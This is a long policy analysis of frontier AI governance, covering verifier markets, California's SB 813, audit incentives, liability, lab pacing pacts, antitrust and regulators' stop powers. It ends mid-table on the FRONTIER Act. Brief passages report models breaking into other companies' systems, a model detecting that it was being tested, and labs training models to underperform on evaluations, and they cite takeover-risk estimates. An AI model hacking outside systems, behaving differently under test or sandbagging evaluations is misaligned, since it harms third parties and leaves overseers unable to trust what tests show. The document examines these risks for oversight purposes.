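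*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how good practice spreads through hiring, as part of what Amodei calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

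### What customers and rivals miss

The race to the top works best on what recruits and journalists can see. Altman quickly matched Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators, but the access OpenAI granted two months later was much narrower. Safety frameworks also spread among labs within months in 2023, but by 2026 several of the same labs had weakened their commitments to pause. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He also admits a tension in his strategy, since a leading lab has the most influence over the others but its lead speeds up the whole field.

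Customers are good judges of faults they meet often, such as invented facts or broken code, but poor judges of rare disasters. If one lab's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and another's has a 0.1% chance, there is about a 99% chance that neither will cause one that year. The two products will then look equally safe to customers. Meta's delay of Muse fits this pattern, because an insecure agent can harm its users, and they would notice.

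Even customers who could see a catastrophic risk would have little reason to pay to remove it. Most victims of an engineered pathogen, for example, would never have bought the model that helped make it. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm, of which 2% would fall on the lab's customers. Those customers would pay at most $10 million for the safeguard, so a lab that sells only what customers want would leave it out.

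A contestable market could make this problem worse. In Baumol's theory, if a firm has any unnecessary cost, a competitor can enter and charge less. A safeguard that customers do not value is such a cost, so a newcomer could skip it and undercut the careful lab.

Baumol thought that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable, and frontier AI is far from it. A lab that fails cannot sell back the computing time it spent on training. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that high fixed costs, scarce talent and first-mover advantages push the market for the best models towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still compete closely, but a newcomer would need enormous sums to join them.

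Having several labs also protects the public less if they share a flaw. If three labs each have a 10% chance of missing some dangerous behaviour and their methods are independent, all three will miss it one time in 1,000, but if they all use the same method, they may all miss it one time in ten. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had broken into other companies' systems, so a customer could not have escaped the problem by switching from one to the other.

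Customers can see a lab's speed more easily than its safety. Vipra and Korinek warn that competitive pressure may lead labs to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, while a dominant lab might take more account of the risks. They still do not recommend monopoly, because a flaw in one dominant model could spread through the whole economy and a dominant firm may find it easier to capture its regulator.

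*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day at the start of December. The labs evidently do not expect competition alone to discipline them. This does not prove that competition has failed, since big companies sometimes welcome rules that burden smaller rivals.

### How a market for verifiers would work

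Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, would use competition differently. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which labs buy their oversight from private verifiers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a process with roughly these steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a model must not make it likelier that a terrorist group could develop a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
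2. The government licenses several private verifiers, which must show that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Each verifier turns the outcome into specific tests and rules.
4. Every lab must hire a verifier and meet its requirements, or face penalties. A lab in good standing with its verifier is also in good standing with the government.
5. The government keeps checking the verifiers' results, and suspends or withdraws the licence of any that fail.

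Competition among private verifiers is meant to give them a reason to invest in better and cheaper tests, which governments lack the expertise to design. It is also meant to make a government's threat to withdraw a verifier's licence believable, because labs can move to another verifier. A government with only one verifier might tolerate bad work because it had no replacement.

Hadfield accepts that verifiers will want to please labs, but points out that a verifier without a licence has no customers. She thinks labs are probably no more likely to capture private verifiers than to capture public regulators, whose budgets depend on politicians. She writes that the integrity of the regulatory model "rests entirely" on the government's ability to regulate the verifiers.

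Private verifiers are hardest to judge by results when the risks are most severe. A government can count car crashes, but it may have no biological attacks to count. If a lenient verifier doubled the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%, the chance of five years without one would fall only from 95% to 90%. The government could learn more by repeating a sample of the verifiers' tests or planting known faults for them to find, but it would then need some of the expertise that using private verifiers is supposed to make unnecessary.

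### What California adopted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's independent verification law, SB 813, on September 9, 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it the first such law in the nation in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Connecticut had already set up a pilot that spring, which lets the state approve up to five verifiers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

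SB 813 became much weaker on its way through the legislature (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In an early version, the Attorney General would have designated private certifiers, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Later versions dropped that presumption and proposed a state commission instead. Amendments on August 24 then removed the commission and its power to develop safety standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed those amendments but still opposed the bill.

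GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which differs from regulatory markets in important ways:

| Step | Hadfield's proposal | California's final law |
|---|---|---|
| Set outcomes | The government decides what level of risk is acceptable | No required outcomes. Working groups help to identify standards |
| License verifiers | The government licenses several competitors | A state agency designates "independent verification organizations", using criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
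| Make labs use them | Labs must hire one or face penalties | No company has to hire one or undergo an audit |
| Remove bad verifiers | The government withdraws the licence if outcomes are poor | The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, covering problems such as conflicts of interest and false statements |

California has therefore adopted licensing without specifying the outcomes a licence is meant to ensure or requiring reluctant labs to take part. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the agency has another year to write its criteria. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

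The main incentive to use a verifier is that an audit may help a company defend itself in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Business Software Alliance complained that the bill did not explain who identifies a standard, and that companies might feel forced to buy audits to defend themselves. Supporters of auditing may welcome that pressure. The alliance's stronger objection is that the law sets no minimum experience or accreditation for verifiers, so a weak verifier could receive the state's designation. The agency can still fix this when it writes the criteria.

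The law lets a lab pay its verifier at market rates but bans payments that depend on the result. This rule is sensible but narrow, because a lab can still hire a different verifier the next year if it dislikes the report.

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

A lab that chooses its own verifier can look for a lenient one. It can compare the verifiers' methods and pick the easiest, ask for informal opinions before it signs, or leave after a bad report. Shopping around can work even if every verifier is honest. If each of five verifiers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, a lab that consults all five and uses only the most favourable result has a 41% chance of getting a pass. Over time, lenient verifiers would also attract more customers, while strict ones might go out of business.

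In *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, a Dispatch article about an earlier version of SB 813, Leicht compares private verifiers to the agencies that gave good ratings to risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies faced close scrutiny only after the crash.

Hadfield wants labs to be able to move their data to a new verifier fairly easily, so that verifiers have to compete. But this would also make it easier for labs to leave a strict verifier. The government could require that unresolved findings move with the data and that labs disclose every verifier they have consulted. It could also assign verifiers itself, since auditors in the Gujarat trial reported more honestly at plants that had not chosen them. Verifiers could still compete under that system, by impressing the government with the quality of their tests instead of winning over the labs.

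### When auditing markets reward poor audits

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models how audit quality depends on the way governments pay auditors. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and each tends to copy its most successful peers. An auditor that invests in good tools catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but loses 1 unit of money because its fees don't cover the tools. An auditor that doesn't invest catches none and breaks even. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before they decide whether to take precautions. In the main example, a company that skips precautions works 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% risk of disaster.

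The government cannot directly tell good auditors from poor ones, but it can offer them money. One option, a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company an auditor catches, fails even though the government pays only for results. Companies behave safely when they face a good auditor, so the good auditor catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses 1 unit, while the poor auditor breaks even. In the long run, auditors stop investing and companies stay unsafe.

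Alternatively, the government can pay every auditor 1.2 units and take the money back from any auditor that let an unsafe company through. A good auditor whose company behaves safely now earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 units. A poor auditor whose company takes risks loses the payment and earns nothing, so good audits pay better. Bova et al. call this scheme "Vigilant Incentives". In their simulations, many auditors became good ones. Others did not, partly because auditors grew complacent once companies were behaving safely.

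Several features of the model make it too optimistic for frontier AI. The government has to discover the failures that auditors missed, ideally before they cause a disaster. The benefits were weaker when the model had only ten AI companies, and the frontier has at most about ten. The model also matches companies with auditors, so companies can't shop around for lenient ones. Better auditing can also slow companies down for little benefit where the risks are low. The result is still a useful warning against judging a verifier by how many faults it finds, since labs that expect a good verifier to look may leave it few to find.

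### Liability and insurance

Liability could improve both kinds of competition. If courts made labs pay for harm to outsiders, a safeguard that protected outsiders would save the lab money, and so might a strict verifier. Liability can be expensive. Thomas reports that weeks before Zuckerberg made his argument, his company, Meta, agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta did not admit wrongdoing. However, the settlement came years after much of the conduct the states complained of, and a similar delay would be far too long in the case of a catastrophe.

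A lab also cannot pay more than it has, so a precaution against a disaster that would cost more than that is worth less to the lab than to society. Suppose a disaster would cost $5 trillion, the lab could pay at most $500 billion, and a precaution would reduce the chance of the disaster by one in 10,000. The precaution is worth $500 million to society but only $50 million to the lab, so a purely self-interested lab would refuse to spend $100 million on it. Leicht suggests that lab leaders may not fear even the losses they could afford, because they expect a powerful enough model to change the world and make them so rich that a lawsuit would hardly matter.

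AI Frontiers would require labs to buy liability insurance instead of letting them hire their own verifiers. An insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for the damage, whereas a verifier mainly risks its reputation and licence. An insurer that charged risky labs too little would tend to lose money, so labs would find it harder to shop for leniency. But insurers limit what they will pay, and one whose policy covers at most $1 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $5 trillion disaster than a $1 billion one. Insurers also have little past experience from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and Fathom points out that they cannot price AI risk until the law is clear about who is liable.

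The insurance system for American nuclear power is a partial solution. Each operator buys private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, all the operators share the excess, up to a combined total of roughly $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. A similar pool would give labs a financial reason to check one another, which ordinary competition does not. The public would still bear any losses beyond the pool.

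Liability rules can also make a lenient verifier more attractive. Fathom describes an Ohio bill under which courts would presume that a developer took reasonable care if it submitted to verification, unless the victim could show otherwise. Labs would then gain legal protection even if they chose a lenient verifier. California's weaker rule seems safer because it leaves courts free to ask how good the audit was.

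### Both kinds of competition against the four conditions

| Condition | Rivalry between labs | Competing licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Weak. Rivals can test released models but not internal ones | Potentially strong if the law guarantees access. California's law does not |
| Contestability | Moderate. Rivals can publish criticism, but the lab need not answer | Moderate. Verifiers can challenge labs and the government can challenge verifiers, but the public also needs a way to dispute a certificate |
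| Speed | Weak. Customers react after release, and courts after the harm | Moderate at best. Verifiers can test before release but need somebody with the power to stop the lab |
| Resistance to switching | Mixed. A lab cannot dismiss its rivals, but they can all lower their standards together | Weak while labs choose their verifiers, stronger if the government assigns them |

Neither kind of competition by itself gives anyone the authority to stop a lab. Hadfield separately proposes a national register of frontier models that commercial buyers would have to check. The government could then quickly halt sales of a model by suspending its registration. The proposal covers models that a developer wants to deploy in the country, so a lab might still be able to use an unregistered model internally.

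Competition among verifiers looks more promising than competition among labs, because a law can change who picks the verifier and what it may inspect but cannot make customers notice a disaster that has not happened yet. Competition among verifiers is worth having only if the government can test their work, assign them to labs and act on what they find. California's law does not yet provide for any of these.

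## Commitments to slow the pace of AI development

Because rivalry gives labs a reason to hurry, some of the people who run them now propose pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Labs would keep training models, but more slowly. If several labs promise one another to do this, each lab's rivals become part of its external governor, because they can speed up again if it breaks its promise.

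### What labs and their employees have proposed

The AI lab employees who signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. An early count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, including many senior researchers. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slowing AI could delay new cures, but they support preparing the option now in case the risks prove serious.

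In September Amodei proposed three steps, which he hopes could buy a year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability:

1. Each lab lets in embedded evaluators, who can check any promise about its pace.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

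On November 30 he added five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

1. Labs assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
2. A government agency or an approved third party tests models and audits labs, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
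3. Labs must accept embedded evaluators.
4. After a large jump in capability, a lab waits about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. The regulator can extend the wait.
5. Safety and security standards rise with a model's capability, and the authorities can stop a model that falls short.

The waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).

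Anthropic has also acted alone, moving the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It says it will wait longer if security and alignment are not ready. It is also trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period. According to its *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other labs were working to comparable standards.

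| Commitment or proposal | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each lab | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI, on different terms |
| Later start for the next model | Anthropic | Delayed by at least six weeks |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successor | Anthropic | On trial |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every frontier lab | Congress | No law |
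| Shared limits on capability | Several labs | Proposed, with no first limit |
| Slowdown that includes China | Governments | A hotline for reporting incidents, but no limits |

The commitments in the top three rows do not wait for anyone else, but Anthropic's two delays are only pledges.

### A game between two labs

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that each lab would most like to race while its rival slows. Lab leaders say they would rather everyone slowed down. If they mean it, they face an easier problem, which game theorists call an assurance game. Suppose two labs, A and B, get these monthly payoffs, with A's first:

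| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A knows what B will do, A does best to do the same. It gets 6 rather than 4 by slowing when B slows, and 2 rather than 0 by racing when B races. Let q be the probability A assigns to B slowing. Slowing is then worth 6q to A, and racing is worth 4q + 2(1 − q), so A slows only if q is at least one half. Two labs that both want to slow down may therefore race if neither trusts the other to slow.

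Inspection can solve this problem without any penalty. Once A can see that B has slowed, A wants to slow as well, and neither gains by cheating. Anthropic made a promise of this kind in June, saying it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has had a clause that works in the opposite direction, letting the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*).

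Now suppose that racing in secret while the rival slows is worth 10 a month instead of 4. A lab would then gain by cheating until somebody noticed, after which both labs would race and get 2 a month. If the agreement has 12 months to run and inspectors take d months to discover a breach, the lab's choices are worth:

- Keep the promise: 12 × 6 = 72
- Break it: 10d + 2(12 − d) = 24 + 8d

If inspectors need three months to detect a broken promise, breaking it is worth 48 to the lab, so the lab keeps it. If they need nine months, breaking it is worth 96, and the lab breaks it. When inspection takes less than six months, "I slow if you slow" is credible without a court to enforce it, because the prospect of the rival racing again is enough to deter the lab.

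Inspectors have less time to catch cheating when secret work produces a bigger lead. If secret work were worth 30 a month because the lab's AI was rapidly improving its successor, the lab would gain by cheating unless inspectors found out within about seven weeks. The promise fails completely if the lab can build an unbeatable lead before anyone notices, since its rival's threat to race again would then do it little harm. Fast self-improvement could therefore break an agreement that would have held when progress was slower.

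A fixed end date also weakens the agreement. If four months remain and inspectors need three to detect a violation, a lab's payoff is 24 if it keeps its promise and 32 if it breaks it. The labs would do better to renew the agreement well before it expires, so that a lab that cheats always stands to lose a long period of cooperation.

These payoffs are invented, and the real frontier has more than two labs. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that risk assessments trusted by every lab could let them all slow down a little at a time. The group also calls this very fragile, because if one lab quit, the others could start racing again.

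### What "slower" would mean

A promise to go half as fast has no settled meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares two popular graphs of AI progress. An index of benchmark scores rises in a shallow straight line, while the length of tasks that AI can complete curves steeply upwards. Whether the pace of progress had halved would depend on which graph was used. A commitment is easier to judge if it limits something countable, or names a point that no lab will pass until it has met a condition.

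Computing power is the easiest thing to count. AI Futures Project suggests that labs might have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. A lab could cheat by having a friendly customer use its model to generate training data and then buying the data back, so the group would ban labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. A lab could also label ordinary research as safety work. To discourage this, the group proposes making labs publish nearly everything they do with the safety share, so that rivals could use any advance without doing the research themselves.

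Limits on computing can lose their effect as training methods improve. If a lab learns to train twice as efficiently, 5% of its computing power achieves what 10% did before. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

Another approach limits how much AI contributes to AI research. Amodei's waiting period does this, and AI Futures Project suggests a longer one, in which labs could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If Epoch AI's index keeps rising at its recent pace, a 14-day wait would leave a lab's research tools about half a point behind its best model, compared with 3.5 points for 90 days and 10.5 for nine months. Anthropic's trial is therefore more useful as a rehearsal than as a way to slow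 development.

Anthropic may still use a new model for safety and security research during the 14 days. That exception is sensible, but a better way to find a model's mistakes can also make the next model more capable. A lab could also keep training an old model and count its age from the original date.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would limit capability itself. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes perplexity as a shared measure. It shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model's uncertainty, on average, equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about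 2.7 to 2.1.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a score of around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants labs to agree on a limit and not pass it until they have, for example, a better way to monitor what models do. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

Perplexity leaves out a great deal, as Pachocki acknowledges. It doesn't measure the gains from teaching a model to reason step by step. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph despite almost three years of progress between them. A lab could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable in later stages of training.

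Any capability limit also gives a lab a reason to make its model look less capable than it is. The lab could train the model to underperform on tests, or submit an earlier version. Auditors could train the model further on the tested skill to see whether hidden ability appears, and search the lab's records for signs that it had taught the model to fail.

Finally, a commitment could set a minimum time between checks, or forbid the next major training run until reviewers have finished with the last model. Records of when building and checking took place would show whether the lab complied. A lab could avoid such a rule by making many small updates, none of which counts as a major step. Counting the total change since the last review would prevent this, but would again require a measure of capability.

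No single measure is enough, but computing limits combined with a waiting period look like the best start, because inspectors could check both mainly from records of which jobs ran, on which chips and with which model's help. Capability scores would then show whether the limits were working.

### Checking a slowdown inside a lab and abroad

Nobody outside Anthropic can yet confirm its delay from published evidence. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post by a software developer, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough. The best public evidence is the company's share prospectus of October 26, which mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but the prospectus does not show how much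 the delay slowed the company.

Anthropic could fix much of this with little effort. It could give METR, which already works inside the company, the planned date of each large training run in advance, and let METR report any change. METR could also publish a summary of which jobs used a new model during the 14 days and how many of those jobs METR considered safety work. Interviews with staff would help catch work the company had left out of the logs.

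Comparing labs is harder because they must use the same definitions without revealing their secrets to each other. An auditor with access to the labs could protect those secrets by reporting only whether each lab had stayed within its limits. For perplexity, labs would also need a common test, since OpenAI's published scores were measured on its own internal code. A third party could keep a private collection of new text and score every model on it. The scores would have to be per character instead of per token, because labs divide text into tokens differently. Even then, a model trained mostly on code would have an advantage on code.

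Inspectors of an agreement between countries have to assume that a government might help its labs to cheat. AI Futures Project therefore wants checks built into hardware, including network taps, which record the traffic between machines. The taps could help to distinguish training from serving customers, because training usually involves much more traffic. They would not reveal "dark compute", meaning unmonitored data centres outside the agreement. If governments wanted a slowdown before such tools existed, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips, which would be easier to check but very expensive.

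Anthropic has cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Under the American-Soviet treaty of 1987, inspectors could count missiles and watch crews destroy them. A data centre is at least as easy to find as a missile base, but its chips can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model within hours.

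### The antitrust problem

American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Felstead explains that courts normally treat such an agreement as illegal without considering the reasons for it, and that they might treat a joint pause in AI development the same way. Safety may be no defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that bidding against each other on price would endanger the public.

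Written commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating make a slowdown more credible, but they also create legal risk because they help prove that an agreement exists. Labs that fear a lawsuit therefore have a reason to make vague promises that nobody can check.

On September 18, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. In October, the Trump administration described the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the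 Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Labs may not need a broad antitrust exemption. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A lab can also slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law. Felstead thinks separate contracts with a shared auditor would be safer than a direct pact, but still risky if one lab's failed test obliged the others to stop. The antitrust objection to a private pact is therefore serious. The cleanest solution is for Congress to require every frontier lab to slow down, which would mostly remove the objection because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei's five principles take this approach.

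### Whether China would overtake

If American labs slow down and Chinese labs do not, China might take the lead. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times attacked Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back. Neither reaction makes an early treaty likely.

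Chinese labs partly depend on American progress. They train on American models' answers, copy published methods and buy training materials once they become cheap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy.

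Suppose the American lead is seven months and American labs drop to half speed. If Chinese labs continue at full speed, they catch up in 14 months. If having less to copy slows them by a quarter, they take 28 months. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up even if American labs stopped completely. These estimates are rough, and public releases may be a poor guide to what labs have in private.

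The objection is therefore strong against an American halt with no end date, but weak against a delay of a few months, which is all that any lab has tried. Racing might not protect the lead either. If Chinese spies can steal the best American models, a lab may end up further ahead by taking six weeks to improve its security.

### Who gains from a slowdown

A slowdown could protect the companies already in front. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford the new rules. Audits and evaluators do favour incumbents, because they cost a small lab a larger share of its income, but a limit on the most capable models holds back the leaders while others catch up. Amodei's proposal would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which spares most start-ups but not a newcomer trying to join the leaders.

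Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's November essay came eleven days after its shares began trading, and that it had meanwhile released new products as planned. Anthropic had also circulated a draft bill in Congress that was much weaker than the five principles. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei now says federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed. He may have changed his mind, but a bill that a company promotes is better evidence of what it wants than an essay is.

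A slowdown can be useful even if the company's motive is selfish. Outside checks matter more in that case, because a company that profits from looking careful can gain from a delay that requires little sacrifice.

### What the extra time is for

Slowing development does not by itself make models safer. If a lab takes 18 months instead of 12 to build a model it cannot control, the danger is only delayed by six months. Amodei accepts this, and thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers have plenty to study in today's models.

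AI Futures Project worries that limiting research to a fixed share of computing would gain most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. Time would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research. Ideally, the group would limit risk instead of speed, with outside assessors estimating each lab's chance of causing a catastrophe. A lab with good evidence of safety could then continue quickly. But such estimates are subjective, so labs could lobby the assessors, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

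As an illustration, the group supposes that racing ahead would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a well-run American scheme might reduce this to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. These figures are guesses, but even people who favour pacing do not expect it to be enough.

A commitment to slow down should state the conditions that must be met before the lab speeds up again, and someone other than the lab should decide whether they have been met. OpenAI's release of Astra shows why. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI paused its largest training run for several weeks because the model was so good at hacking. Testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

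### How pacing fares on the four conditions

Visibility is weak today because the public depends on the labs' own accounts of their plans and delays. It could become strong inside a lab if evaluators checked computing records and the use of new models. Visibility across borders will probably remain poor until governments have hardware they trust.

Decisions under these commitments are also hard to contest. No outsider can make Anthropic reconsider whether it is ready to resume training in January. Amodei's principles would require the authorities to follow clear procedures when they block a model, which could let labs dispute mistaken orders. He would also need to allow outside experts to dispute a decision to let a model proceed.

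Pacing helps most with speed. It gives every other governor more time to act, and a waiting period works as a stop agreed in advance. But a 14-day wait gives them very little time, and a pact between labs works only if inspectors can catch a lab that is cheating before its lead becomes decisive.

A voluntary commitment to slow down barely binds a lab, since the lab can shorten its own delay at any time. A pact between labs is somewhat stronger because a lab that leaves must expect its rivals to race, though the labs could all agree to abandon it. Only a law would take the decision away from the labs, and Congress has not passed one.

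## Public regulators and industry standards bodies

Only a law can oblige an unwilling lab to open its records or stop a training run. Even then, the regulator needs a government that lets it act and staff who understand the models. Two American proposals from July 2026 would create new governors. One is a bill in Congress, and the other is a plan by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded standards body.

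### What a law can add

An evaluator enters a lab by invitation, but a law can require the lab to give access. It would then be illegal for the lab to withhold test results or stop staff from answering questions.

A law can also impose penalties, which raise s, the amount a lab loses when it is caught. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which would do little to deter a lab that gains $100 million from one violation. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For a lab with revenue of $40 billion, that is $1.2 billion, enough to deter the same violation if the chance of detection is at least one in twelve.

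Finally, a law can grant stop authority, which comes in several strengths. Suppose a regulator's testers find that a new model gives useful help with making a pathogen:

- A regulator that can recommend may advise the lab to add a filter, and the lab may decline.
- A regulator that can delay may hold the release for a set period, after which the lab can go ahead even if it has changed nothing.
- A regulator that can refuse may keep the model off the market until the lab fixes the problem.
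- A regulator that can recall may order the lab to withdraw a model already in use, unless people have already downloaded its weights.

### Who holds these powers today

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 for new general-purpose models, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Recommend | Officials can advise a lab, which can ignore them | Same as California | The European Commission |
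| Delay | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody can impose a waiting period before release |
| Refuse | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody has to approve a release |
| Recall | Nobody | Nobody | The European Commission, which can also restrict a model's availability |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

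The state laws mainly produce information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require incident reports as well as risk frameworks. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, and the RAISE Act creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. New York's legislature originally voted to ban releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits the ban.

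The European Commission has much more power. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and tell a company to reduce a risk or recall the model. The AI Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a company that does not comply. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the act's duties. Labs that sign it promise not to proceed with a model whose risks they themselves judge unacceptable. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the act.

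The Commission's powers also have geographical limits. A lab could withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it in California. Enforcement began only four months ago, so there is little evidence of how boldly the Commission will act.

The American government has no equivalent law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on December 2 that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Even so, officials used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline in June. The federal government can therefore sometimes stop a model, but under a law that was not designed for judging whether AI is safe.

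### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on July 23. Its strictest rules cover developers that, over three years, have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

Each of these labs would have to hire a licensed private verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The verifier would judge whether the lab was adequately controlling catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use. It would report to the government and the lab at the same time, at least every six months, so the lab could not soften a report before officials saw it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and could order extra assessments at any time.

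The labs would still choose their own verifiers. A verifier could lose its licence for poor work, but the bill protects it from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it committed wilful misconduct. That protection might attract more verifiers, but it also reduces what a lenient one has to lose.

The standard for adequate control is also debatable. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. It could pass if its benefits were worth $20 billion, even if customers got most of the benefits and other people suffered most of the harm.

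A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the Secretary can order a stop, which can cover training, internal use or release. If everyone took the longest time the bill allows, but the Secretary acted as soon as the warning arrived, events would run as follows:

| Day | What happens |
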